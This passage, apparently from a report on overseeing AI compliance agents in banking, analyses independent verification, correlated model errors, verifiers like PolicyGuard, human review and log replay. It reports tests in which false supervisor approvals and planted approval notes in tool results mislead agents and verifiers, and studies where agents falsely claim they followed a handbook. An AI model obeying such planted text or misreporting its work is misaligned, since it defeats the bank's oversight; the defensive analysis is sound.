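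A gate that only enforces required checks should disrupt payments less than these figures suggest. Most refusals in the tests came from rules about whom an agent may pay or how much it may lose, whereas the importer's bank has to run its five checks anyway. The extra delays would come from service outages, expired receipts and badly written rules, all of which the bank can measure and reduce. It can rerun expired checks automatically and count how many held payments an analyst later releases unchanged.

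The remaining delays will affect customers whose names resemble those on a sanctions list more often than others, and a delay may cause a small importer to lose an order that a larger one could postpone.

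## What makes a second verification path independent

A gate can confirm that the bank screened the supplier's director before releasing the 48,000 euros, but not that it screened the right person. To catch such errors, the bank can have another system or a person also judge the case. This helps only if the second judgement doesn't repeat the first one's mistake. An independent verification path is a second way to reach a decision without relying on the first agent's inputs, reasoning or authority.

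### Five lines of independence

Two paths can be separate in some respects and joined in others, so a bank needs to ask about five things.

| Line | What to ask | What happens if both paths share it |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | Where does each path get its facts? | One false document misleads both |
| Model | Do both use the same language model? | Text that works on one works on the other |
| Instructions | Do both follow the same prompt and policy file? | One bad edit weakens both |
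| Authority to release | Can one path send the money without the other? | A customer has to mislead only one |
| Management | Does the same team run both? | One bribed or hurried manager can loosen both |

The source of a fact is whoever first supplied it, even if another system now stores it. If the bank copied the director's false name from the supplier's papers into its customer database, a second path that reads the database gets the same false name. A different source helped in Bank of Scotland's case, where a separate check with its own list recognised the customer whom sanctions screening had missed.

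The kind of independence that matters most depends on how the agent went wrong. If it carelessly overlooked a document, almost any second reader might notice. If the supplier's documents list the wrong director, only a different data source helps. If an insider has raised the manual-review limit in the policy file, the second path needs its own copy of the policy and a manager who doesn't answer to that insider.

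### The old rule about entering and approving payments

Banks have long barred the person who enters a payment from approving it, a form of separation of duties. The OCC (2000) linked some bank losses to missing separation of duties in a booklet it has since replaced. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (2025), no single control is enough to prevent fraud, but fraud is easier where banks don't separate and rotate duties.

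Banks recommend the same rule to their business customers. HTB's *Dual Controls Reduce Risk Of Corporate Fraud* explains that the rule stops both a dishonest employee and an outsider who has stolen one employee's login. A misled compliance agent resembles the stolen login because, in both cases, an outsider is using authority that the bank gave to somebody else.

Rules requiring a second approver often have exceptions. In South Shore Bank's *Payments Approval*, a guide for business customers, a payment needs a second approver only if it reaches a set threshold and the business has somebody else who can approve it. Unlike a one-person company, a bank has an alternative, so if its second path is out of service, it should hold the payment instead of letting the first agent decide alone.

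Separation of duties mainly covers who has authority to release a payment. When both parties are people, they also bring different memories and motives to the decision. Two copies of the same model with separate logins satisfy the wording of the rule but lack those differences. The rule also never guaranteed separate data, so a supervisor who approves the importer's payment after reading the same invoice as the clerk can miss the same lie.

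### Common arrangements

Banks can add a second check in several ways, and some of them add very little.

| Arrangement | What differs from the first agent | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reviews its own decision | Only the request to look again | Anything it already believes |
| The same model starts afresh on the full file | The conversation so far, and perhaps the instructions | False documents, and text that works on that model |
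| Another model reads the agent's summary | The model | Whatever the summary omits or gets wrong |
| Another model reads the full file | The model | False documents |
| Another model looks up the facts itself | The model and the data | Errors in the records it consults |

A second model that reads only the agent's summary never sees most planted instructions, but it also can't check the evidence. If the agent writes that the importer has one owner, the second model can't discover that the papers show two. The reasons in a summary can also be persuasive, as they were for one of the models that Luo and colleagues tested.

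None of these arrangements helps much if the agent can proceed with a transaction that the second check has rejected. The bank has to require both approvals and enforce that requirement outside both models.

### How often both checkers miss

Suppose two checkers review every payment the bank ought to stop. One misses a share *p*₁ of them and the other a share *p*₂. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share that both miss:

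**P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))**

*r* is the correlation between the two checkers' misses. It is 0 if they miss payments independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same payments. The term *p*₁*p*₂ is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses.

The formula is a rearrangement of the definition of correlation, which is the covariance of the two misses divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is P(both miss) − *p*₁*p*₂, and the standard deviation of an event with probability *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

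If each checker misses 5%, the results are as follows.

| *r* | Both miss | Out of 1,000 bad payments | Share of one checker's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 2 or 3 | 95% |
| 0.26 | 1.5% | 15 | 70% |
| 0.39 | 2.1% | 21 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 26 | 47.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 50 | 0% |

A bank that assumed independence would expect two or three bad payments in a thousand to get through, but with a correlation of *r* = 0.5, about ten times as many do.

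Shared data alone can produce a correlation of this size. Suppose that 2% of bad payments come with false documents that fool anyone who reads them, and that both checkers rely on those documents. Each checker also makes unrelated errors that bring its total miss rate to 5%. The two checkers then miss the same payment in about 2.1% of bad payments, which corresponds to *r* = 0.39. Better models could reduce the unrelated errors, but the joint miss rate can't fall below 2% until one of the checkers gets its facts from another source.

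These rates also assume an ordinary mix of cases. A customer who knows which cases fool both checkers will send only those, so the average is a poor guide to how often that customer will get past them.

### Shared mistakes among language models

Using two different models seems an obvious way to reduce *r*, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers. A bank that picks the two best models on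 the market may therefore get a pair whose errors are unusually similar.

Adding more models brings diminishing returns. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example by deciding whether one followed from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A panel of *k* judges with average correlation *r* is worth roughly *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes, or 2.2 for this panel. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine gave the same answer, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

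Some of those items also divide human readers, so part of the overlap may reflect hard questions, but Kohli estimates that difficulty explains only a small part of the panel's shortfall. Models also fail together in mathematics, where answers are clearer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). An estimate from pairwise correlations had predicted only about 2%. The formula for two checkers is exact, but a bank with three or more can't use pairwise correlations to work out how often they all fail, and has to count those failures directly.

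Gorbett and colleagues, at Capital One and Columbia University, tested whether choosing models from different families solves the problem. They had 15 openly downloadable models judge whether claims were true, and read each model's judgement from both its answers and its internal activity. With one method of reading the internal activity, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another method, that share was slightly higher across families than within them.

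A more accurate checker can reduce shared misses more than one from a different company. By the formula, if both checkers miss 5%, lowering *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate at which both miss from 2.0% to 1.5%, while keeping *r* at 0.36 and halving one checker's misses reduces it to 1.35%. In the same study, the share of false claims accepted by both models ranged from 0.5% to 29% depending on the pair and the dataset, so the bank has to test the pair it plans to use.

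To test whether two checkers miss bad payments independently, a bank needs payments it knows are bad, which it can invent. If each checker misses 5% of 1,000 invented cases, the bank should see two or three joint misses if the checkers are independent, and about 26 if the correlation between their misses, *r*, is 0.5. A hundred cases would be too few, because even at *r* = 0.5 there is about a 7% chance of seeing no joint misses. The bank should also count misses separately for forged papers, false approvals and planted text, since two checkers may be independent on one and fail together on another.

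Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for real cases, where the bank doesn't know the right answer. It presents each model with a claim and, separately, its opposite, for instance that the supplier's director is the man on the sanctions list and that he isn't. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. But the test can't detect a mistake that both models make consistently. If both have the wrong name for the director, they will accept that he isn't on the list, reject that he is, and appear reliable.

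None of these studies tested compliance work, so the correlations are only a rough guide to what a bank would find.

### PolicyGuard

The most detailed test of a separate verifier comes from customer service. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, placed a second language model between an agent and the systems it operates. The agent can look things up freely, but whenever it tries to change something, such as a booking, the following happens:

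1. Software intercepts the request before it takes effect.
2. The verifier reads the full conversation, the company's policy and a checklist for that type of action, which a model wrote from the policy in advance.
3. It marks each item on the checklist as met or not met. Its instructions tell it to trust facts that tool results confirm, not facts the customer merely claims.
4. It passes the action, or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing.

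The team tested this on a public benchmark of simulated customers, with 50 tasks for an airline, 114 for a shop and 114 for a phone company. A task counted as a success only if the agent handled it correctly in all four attempts. In the main tests, the verifier used the same model as the agent. The team compared the results with those of ToolGuard, the guard code that Zwerdling and colleagues generate from policy documents.

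| Airline tasks | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

Nearly all of PolicyGuard's gain came from the 24 airline tasks in which the agent should refuse. With the verifier, all three models refused correctly every time. On the other 26 airline tasks, where the agent should act, results stayed the same for two models and improved slightly for Claude. The agent completed only one more task for the shop (59.6% to 60.5%) and one more for the phone company (19.3% to 20.2%).

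The team also had GPT 5.4 review its own actions, using the same policy and checklist. This raised its airline score by 4 points, while the separate verifier raised it by 12. The verifier was also GPT 5.4, so its larger gain probably came from having a different job and the power to block. This suggests that a bank would benefit from separating roles and authority even before it pays for a second supplier.

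The evidence for this is thin, though. The gap between self-review and the verifier is four tasks out of 50, and the team tried self-review with only one model. The improvement over no guard is better established, because across the three models combined, only PolicyGuard got 20 tasks right that the unguarded agent got wrong, while the reverse happened on five. All the tasks were synthetic, and none involved banking.

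ToolGuard did badly with two of the models because it blocked too much. It stopped 71% to 79% of attempted changes, compared with 37% to 58% for PolicyGuard, and its fixed error messages often led agents to retry blindly. Guard code is also hard to generate. When Zwerdling and colleagues tested their own method, the best code passed an average of 82% of their hand-written checks when people had matched the policy to the tools, and 75% when a model had.

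The comparison may still be unfair to ToolGuard. Kang and colleagues say its code can't see the conversation, but in their later work on a system called PolicyGuide, they list ToolGuard among the guards that can. Zwerdling and colleagues give cancelling a booking without the customer's explicit confirmation as an example of a violation, which code can't detect from booking records alone. The results therefore apply to the version of ToolGuard that Kang's team ran, not to guard code in general.

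The verifier added 13 to 45 seconds to each airline task on average, and at most one or two cents. Yu and colleagues, who built the NOMOS gate, found that their own version of PolicyGuard increased the running time of their simulations by 74%. A bank that has already put a payment on hold could accept either delay.

### Three tests with false approvals

Kang and colleagues also tried to mislead GPT 5.4 and its verifier on the 24 tasks that called for a refusal. The table shows how many they handled correctly in all four attempts.

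| What the agent and verifier encountered | No guard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 18 | 24 |
| A customer who falsely claims that a supervisor has approved the request | 18 | 21 |
| A customer who falsely claims to have completed the required steps earlier | 17 | 23 |
| Look-up results containing a false note of administrator approval | 16 | 22 |

PolicyGuard did better than the unguarded agent in every test, but it lost three tasks to the false supervisor approval, more than to either of the other methods. The false approval is also the easiest of the three for a bank's customer to try. There were so few tasks that the differences between the tests could be chance. The wording of each false claim was also fixed, so the results don't show how PolicyGuard would do against customers who adapt.

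In the test with planted notes, a change got through to the system in 2 of 96 runs with the verifier, compared with 11 without it, and the planted note didn't directly cause either of the two. But the verifier's instructions don't protect it against planted notes, because they tell it to trust tool results over customers' claims, and the note arrived inside a tool result. A payment reference that the importer wrote would reach a bank's verifier the same way.

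The verifier could also be wrong without any manipulation. In two airline tasks, it relied on the first agent for a fact it should have looked up. It accepted the agent's false statements that a gift card would cover a $192 fare difference in one task and that a flight existed on the requested date in the other. The booking system rejected both actions, so no harm followed, but a payment system wouldn't necessarily reject a transfer to the wrong company.

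### Why the proposed action isn't enough

A bank could try to protect its verifier from deception by showing it only the proposed action, but Kang and colleagues prove that this has an unavoidable drawback.

Let *a* be a proposed action and *h* its history, meaning the conversation and everything the agent has looked up. In the importer's case, *a* is a request to release 48,000 euros to the supplier. In history *h*₁, an analyst has established that the supplier's director isn't the man on the sanctions list, while in *h*₂ nobody has. The request is the same in both, but the bank should allow it after *h*₁ and block it after *h*₂.

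A guard that sees only the request *a* must give the same answer, *g*(*a*), for both histories, so it must be wrong in at least one. A more powerful model would do no better, because the request doesn't contain the information needed to tell the histories apart.

The theorem also measures the cost. Let *p*(*h*, *a*) be the probability that the action complies with policy, given its history, and suppose the guard gives each action a score between 0 and 1 as its estimate of that probability. Measured by the squared error of those scores, the smallest possible extra error from ignoring the history is:

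**E[Var(*p*(*H*, *A*) | *A*)]**

The extra error is how much the right answer varies between histories that lead to the same action, averaged over all actions. If the right answer never varies, seeing only the action adds no error. If nine in ten identical release requests are proper, the guard's best score for each is 0.9, and the extra error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. In practice, the guard can only let all ten through, including the improper one, or block them all.

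In one experiment, the verifier could read the policy, the tool calls and their results, but not the customer's or agent's messages. The agent succeeded in none of the 104 runs where it should have made a change, compared with 26% when the verifier could also read the messages.

### Reading the conversation without believing it

If the bank lets the verifier read the whole conversation, the verifier has the facts it needs but also sees every lie the first agent read, which raises the correlation between their mistakes. Those lies can't fool a verifier that reads only the proposed action, but it then can't tell a proper release from an improper one.

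The theorem requires the guard to know what came before, but the guard doesn't have to learn this from the customer. Kang and colleagues counted 43 requirements in the airline's policy, 29 of which depended on something other than the proposed action. By their classification, 10 of those 29 need only a look-up in the airline's records, 15 need the conversation, and four need both. A guard that never read a message could therefore check 24 of the 43 requirements, the 14 that depend only on the proposed action and the 10 that need only the records.

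The share should be higher for the importer's payment. Many of the airline's rules concern whether the agent asked a question or the customer agreed to something. The bank mainly needs to know the amount, who owns the companies, what the screening found and whether an authorised person has cleared the match, all of which have better sources than the chat.

The verifier in *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) accepts the customer's messages as evidence of what the customer wants and agrees to, but accepts factual claims only if tool results confirm them. When simulated customers made false claims about what they were entitled to, attacks succeeded in 8.7% of runs with PolicyGuide, 12.5% with the earlier PolicyGuard and 20% with no guard. Each setup had only 80 runs, so the difference between the two verifiers is three runs.

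PolicyGuide also shows that a verifier can judge an action correctly and still lack the authority to stop it. It blocks an improper action once and explains what is missing, but if the agent immediately repeats the request, the action goes through. It also lets the agent continue if the verifier fails. The team chose this so that conversations wouldn't stall, which may be reasonable for airline bookings. A bank that did the same would get the verifier's opinion on a transaction without requiring its approval.

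### Fetching the facts again

The strongest arrangement for the importer's payment is a second path that starts with only the case number and collects the facts itself. It would work like this:

1. It reads the payer, payee, account number and amount from the payment order.
2. It gets the names of the supplier's owner and director from the company register, and asks the supplier's bank for the director's date of birth.
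3. It runs its own sanctions search on those names.
4. It looks in the bank's approval records for anyone who has cleared the match, and checks that the clearance covers this payment.
5. Ordinary software compares these facts with the ones the first agent used, and holds the payment if they differ.

Comparing the supplier's papers with the register matters as much as the new search. If the papers and the register name different directors, that is itself a reason for suspicion. A second path that searched only for the name in the register might find no match and approve the payment, without anyone noticing that the supplier had lied.

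The table compares this path with the two simpler kinds of verifier.

| What went wrong | Verifier that reads the whole file | Verifier that sees only the release request | Path that fetches the facts again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice contains planted instructions | May follow them too | Isn't exposed, but can't tell whether the checks ran | Doesn't read the invoice |
| The importer falsely claims a supervisor's approval | May believe it | Can't tell | Finds no approval on record |
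| The supplier's papers name the wrong director | Uses the same wrong name | Can't tell | Finds a different name in the register |
| The supplier filed a false name with the register | Uses the false name | Can't tell | Uses it too, unless the supplier's bank knows better |
| The importer's contract makes no business sense | May notice | Can't tell | Misses it |
| An insider has loosened the definition of a near match | Follows the new definition | Can't tell | Follows it too, unless it has its own copy of the policy |

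A gate can block improper actions without stopping agents from doing their work. Sankar and colleagues built one that checks every proposed action against a formal policy. In simulated customer service, agents made at least 33 tool calls that the policy forbids without the gate and none with it. When its refusals included an explanation, the share of tasks agents completed didn't differ significantly from the share without the gate.

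A check against records can approve a wrong payment if it confirms only that the payee is genuine. The NOMOS gate allowed payments to anyone the user had paid before, so in 8 of 288 attacks the agent sent the money that the attacker had asked for to a familiar payee instead. The second path therefore has to confirm what the importer ordered, as well as whether the supplier exists.

A fresh look-up also takes time and sometimes fails. Some registers publish directors' names but not owners', some foreign registers are slow, and the supplier's bank may not reply until the next day. If the second path can't get a fact, it should report the fact as unknown and leave the payment on hold. It shouldn't rely on the supplier's papers instead, because a dishonest supplier could then defeat the check by registering in a country whose records are hard to reach.

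Some facts have no independent source. Only the importer can explain why a three-week-old company needs 48,000 euros' worth of furniture, and the explanation can't be checked against any register. The second path can test parts of it, for example by asking the importer's previous bank whether the deposit came from the buyer named in the contract. The rest can only be judged by reading the importer's own explanation. A separate model could do this, with permission only to raise doubts about the payment, not to release it. If the importer deceived that model completely, the bank would lose a possible warning, but every other reason to hold the payment would remain.

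## Human review and re-checking of closed cases

A person can also serve as the second path for the 48,000-euro payment. In the honest run, the analyst opened the screening result, got the director's date of birth from the supplier's bank and recorded why the match was false. A busier analyst could have read only the agent's summary before signing. The gate would treat both signatures the same way, because code can confirm who signed but not what they looked at.

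### When a review is only a signature

Four things largely determine whether a reviewer can catch a misled agent.

| | Only a signature | A real check |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | The agent's finding | The screening result, the supplier's papers and the register entry |
| Time | Two minutes per case | Long enough to get a missing date of birth |
| Access to source records | Through another team, on request | Direct, including a contact at the supplier's bank |
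| Cost of refusing | A held payment counts against the analyst | Holding and releasing count the same |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists similar conditions for overseeing AI in general. Reviewers need to know that they may overrule the system, to have trained on cases where it was wrong, and to be able to overrule it without hurting their careers.

Productivity targets discourage analysts from refusing. An analyst who has to finish 40 cases in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, so an hour spent reaching the supplier's bank takes up the time for five cases. Some banks are aware of the risk. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* (2026) describes a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US bank professionals. In the survey, 34% named reviewers' deference to AI as the greatest human risk to their AI safety work, and 27% named misaligned incentives.

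A bank can look for approvals signed without a real review by checking its own logs, which show how long an analyst had a case open and whether they opened the screening result. Reviewers who rarely reject the agent's recommendations aren't necessarily careless, since the agent may usually be right. But if an analyst approves hundreds of near matches without opening any of the screening results, the bank has no second check on those cases.

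### How a tidy summary misleads

A misled agent writes its summary from the same false information that misled it. If an importer has falsely claimed a supervisor's approval, the summary might list five completed checks, a resolved near match and an approval. A summary of a properly handled case would look the same, so the reviewer can tell the two apart only by opening the approval records.

Agents also falsely report compliance when nobody has deceived them. In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) gave agents 65 office tasks, each with a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages to follow. The best of 30 model set-ups passed 36.2% of attempts, with one missed requirement enough to fail an attempt. In nearly every failed run they examined, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken.

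In one finance task, the handbook required a manager's approval for any unexplained item over $5,000. A junior analyst had approved their own $7,500 expense. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, noticed the item, found the approval message and looked up who had posted it. It confused the junior analyst with the company's financial controller and cleared the item. It then told the real controller that every item over $5,000 had a documented approval. The controller could have discovered the mistake by opening the approval, but nothing in the agent's report suggested a need to check.

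In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) tested whether an agent's written reasons indicate a good decision. An agent investigated 60 simulated transactions, half of them fraudulent, that were hard for a conventional fraud model to classify. The agent had access to that model's score, the accounts' other transfers and similar past cases. It was right in 65.0% of cases, while following the score alone would have been right in 71.7%.

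That gap is only four cases, so it could be chance, and the language model was old. The eight cases where the agent and the fraud model disagreed are more informative. In each, the agent cleared a transaction that the fraud model had scored as more likely fraudulent than not, and six of the eight were fraud. The agent gave coherent reasons every time. It could have passed any case to a person but never did. A bank that lets its agent decide which cases need human review could therefore miss the ones where the agent is confidently wrong.

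### Experiments on over-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the system didn't flag. Compliance reviewers are especially at risk of missing them, because a misled agent usually reports no problems.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest measured effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

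| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after an incorrect suggestion. The suggestions were ratings without explanations, whereas a compliance agent provides a written argument.

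Presenting an AI agent's work more clearly may not stop reviewers from missing its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of how users check an agent that operates a web browser. In the last study, a new display set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. In an earlier study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

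Reviewers can also work hard and still check the wrong things. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected the output of AI coding agents, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. An analyst could similarly spend half an hour on the importer's contract and never compare the director's name with the company register.

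Explicit approval prompts do not reliably stop improper actions either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved agent actions case by case allowed 40% of the ones they saw that went beyond the task. Those who had written their own permission rules beforehand allowed 67%. The comparison was exploratory, but even the lower figure is too high for a bank that relies on approval prompts to stop improper payments.

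*Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group researchers asked more than 1,200 finance and human resources professionals to review a document with several errors. People found fewer errors when they thought a named AI "employee" had written the document than when they thought it came from a person or an AI tool. They also felt less accountable for mistakes. A bank can avoid this effect by not giving its compliance agent a name and a job title.

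Other evidence is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers seven studies in which experts did tasks from their own jobs. Three found much weaker automation bias than studies of online volunteers had, and four found none. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, doctors who received a chatbot's assessment wrote notes that a classifier could barely distinguish from other doctors' notes, which suggests they didn't copy the assessment. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding a language model's analysis to another AI model's advice didn't significantly change how often people followed that advice when it was wrong.

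None of these experiments tested bank analysts clearing alerts. Analysts may resist bad advice better than volunteers do, because they are experts with something to lose. But the radiologists were experts too, and they saw a wrong suggestion in almost a third of the later cases. An analyst whose agent is wrong once in a thousand cases has far less reason to stay alert than they did. "Our brains just aren't good at finding a one-in-a-million error," Patrick Hall of George Washington University told American Banker.

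*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it. Explanations help when checking the advice is much easier than doing the task alone, but otherwise they can increase over-reliance. For the importer's near match, the bank could show the analyst the screening result and identity papers first, record the analyst's decision, and only then reveal the agent's recommendation. If the agent's finding also links each claim to its source and lists what is missing, the analyst can check it in minutes.

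### How many cases should a person review?

The error rates of current models are a strong reason for more human review. Bretton AI, which sells AI services to banks, tested 14 models on 79 anti-money-laundering investigations. Randall (2026), in *Can AI spot AML red flags?*, reports that the models reached the same decision as human analysts in 65% of attempts, but also produced an accurate, defensible record in only 28%. The best model passed 43%. Eight of the 14 missed cases that needed escalation more often than they escalated harmless ones. In complex cases with at least ten counterparties, the average pass rate was 13%.

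An analyst can also do things that an agent usually can't, such as telephone the supplier's bank, recognise an account manager's habit of vouching for the same clients, or question an unusually high price for chairs. The Community Banker (2025), a trade magazine, argues that a person must make the final decision on every alert, because a bank that closes alerts automatically can't defend those decisions later. This is persuasive only if the person investigates, since a signature on a case that nobody checked would also be hard to defend.

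The argument against reviewing everything is that reviewers' attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes a reviewer who has approved 300 routine actions and keeps approving when a malicious one arrives. It reports that safety was highest when people reviewed only some of an agent's actions. Review can also use up the time the agent saves. Sharma cites an industry estimate that false positives already take up about 27% of financial crime teams' working hours.

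Suppose a bank has 400 hours of analyst time a month to review 10,000 alerts that its agent has proposed closing, ten of which involve manipulation. Analysts could spend 2.4 minutes on every alert or 24 minutes on each of the riskiest 1,000. If a quick look catches 10% of manipulated cases and a careful review catches 70%, a quick look at every alert would catch one. Careful review of the riskiest 1,000 would catch about four if six of the ten manipulated cases are among them.

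That advantage depends on how well the bank ranks cases by risk. If only one of the ten manipulated cases is among the 1,000 ranked riskiest, careful review would catch fewer than one on average, slightly worse than the quick look. This could easily happen at a bank whose rankings rely on what customers write.

Most banks would probably do best to review fewer cases before release, but more carefully, and to check a sample of the rest afterwards. They have to keep any human decision the law requires, and they should hire more analysts if they can't give those cases proper attention. They can save time elsewhere by having people approve consequential steps, such as releasing a payment, instead of every search the agent runs.

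### Checking a case after it closes

Re-checking a closed case can reveal how the bank lost money and stop the next payment, though it can't always recover what was lost. It also lets the bank use information that wasn't available before, such as a late reply from the supplier's bank or a new entry in the company register.

The most thorough method is for a second analyst to redo the investigation, starting with only the case number and fetching the facts again, as an independent check would before a transaction is released. Finding a different director in the register shows that the original check failed, unless the director has changed since.

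Planted test cases can also measure how often human reviewers catch manipulation. In American Banker, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends adding errors to AI output, tracking whether reviewers find them and sharing the results anonymously with the team. For example, a bank could plant a file in which the agent has cleared a near match without finding a date of birth. Regular tests also give reviewers more errors to find, which may help them stay alert. The planted cases must look real to reviewers, but the payment system must be unable to send money for them.

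A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch manipulated cases. If they catch 12 of 20 planted cases, their true catch rate could plausibly be between 36% and 81%. If they catch 60 of 60, the bank can be about 95% confident that they would catch at least 95% of similar cases. Both results apply only to the kind of manipulation tested.

Replaying logs takes less work than human review, because a program can check every closed case. The program applies the bank's rules to the stored tool calls and looks for missing or misplaced steps. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a tool for testing agents, includes deliberately faulty logs that the checker must reject. A bank should test its replay program in the same way, for instance with a log that lacks the sanctions search.

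Replay can produce too many findings to be useful. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a system called AgentPex checked runs that had achieved perfect scores for their results. In 449 of the 723 violations it counted for one Claude model, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which broke the instructions but probably harmed nobody. In another 11, the agent did calculations without the required calculator, which could have produced a wrong amount. A bank should sort findings by what could have gone wrong, or a missing sanctions search could end up below hundreds of formatting errors.

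### Right results after a skipped check

In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) used log replay to find runs in which an agent skipped a required check and still got the right result. In their main example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking and says they made it that morning. The airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking, and the agent cancels without looking up the booking date. If the customer told the truth, the final database is correct and an ordinary test passes the run, even though the agent would also have cancelled the booking for a customer who lied.

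The method builds on ToolGuard, the system by Zwerdling and colleagues that turns written policy into guard code:

1. A program finds each action in the log that changed something, such as a cancellation.
2. It runs the guard code for that action with the same details.
3. When the guard code needs a fact, such as the booking date, the program searches the earlier part of the log for a look-up that supplied it. Any look-up that gives the same information counts, but the customer's word doesn't.
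4. If there is none and the final result was correct, the run is a near miss.

The team ran 50 simulated airline tasks four times with each of six models, all since superseded. Depending on the model, near misses made up 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent made a change. The most common failure was not checking that a new flight was available before moving a customer to it. Some agents also reused the payment method from the original booking without checking that it was still valid, much as a compliance agent might rely on last month's sanctions search.

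GPT-5 broke the policy in 12% of its runs, the lowest rate of the six models, but it had the most near misses, at 17% of its runs with changes. A bank that compares agents only by their visible violations could therefore choose one that depends heavily on customers telling the truth.

The *PolicyGuide* paper later applied the measure to individual actions in successful runs. Without a guard, 25.4% of an agent's airline changes and 47.6% of its shop changes lacked a required look-up. The older PolicyGuard verifier did no better overall, with rates of 32.5% and 47.3%. These rates can't be compared directly with the 8% to 17%, because one run can contain several actions.

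The replay program can be wrong. To test it, one researcher labelled about 400 runs by hand. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched the labels exactly, while code written by a GPT-5.1 model found every near miss but raised false alarms about six times in ten. The guard code can also contain mistakes. The team tested only one airline's policy.

The method also has two gaps that matter to a bank. It checks whether the agent looked something up but not whether it acted on the answer, so it would miss the agent that found the self-approved expense and cleared it anyway. Like a gate, it also can't detect false evidence. Replay is a good way to find skipped checks across all cases, but the bank still has to redo some investigations to find false facts.

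### How many closed cases to sample

Suppose one in every 1,000 closed cases was manipulated, and the bank re-checks a random sample. If a share *q* of cases was manipulated, a reviewer recognises a share *d* of those, and the sample contains *n* cases, the chance of finding at least one is:

**P(at least one found) = 1 − (1 − *qd*)ⁿ**

| Cases sampled | Reviewer recognises all | Recognises 80% | Recognises 20% |
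|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 8% | 2% |
| 500 | 39% | 33% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 55% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 91% | 45% |

If about one in 1,000 closed cases was manipulated, a sample of 500 will more likely than not contain none of them. The bank needs to review about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding one, even if the reviewer catches every manipulated case in the sample. If the bank closes 100,000 alerts a year and the same reviewer finds nothing in a sample of 3,000, about 100 of that year's cases could still have been manipulated.

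The last column shows what could happen if reviewers only reread the agent's notes. The notes contain the wrong director's name and an accurate report that the search found no match, so a reader would see nothing wrong. *Reason Less, Verify More* found that in 78% of the failures it observed in airline tasks, the database was left wrong but the transcript showed no sign of a problem. If rereading catches 20% of manipulated cases, the bank needs a sample of about 15,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. Redoing 3,000 investigations properly may well cost less than rereading 15,000 files.

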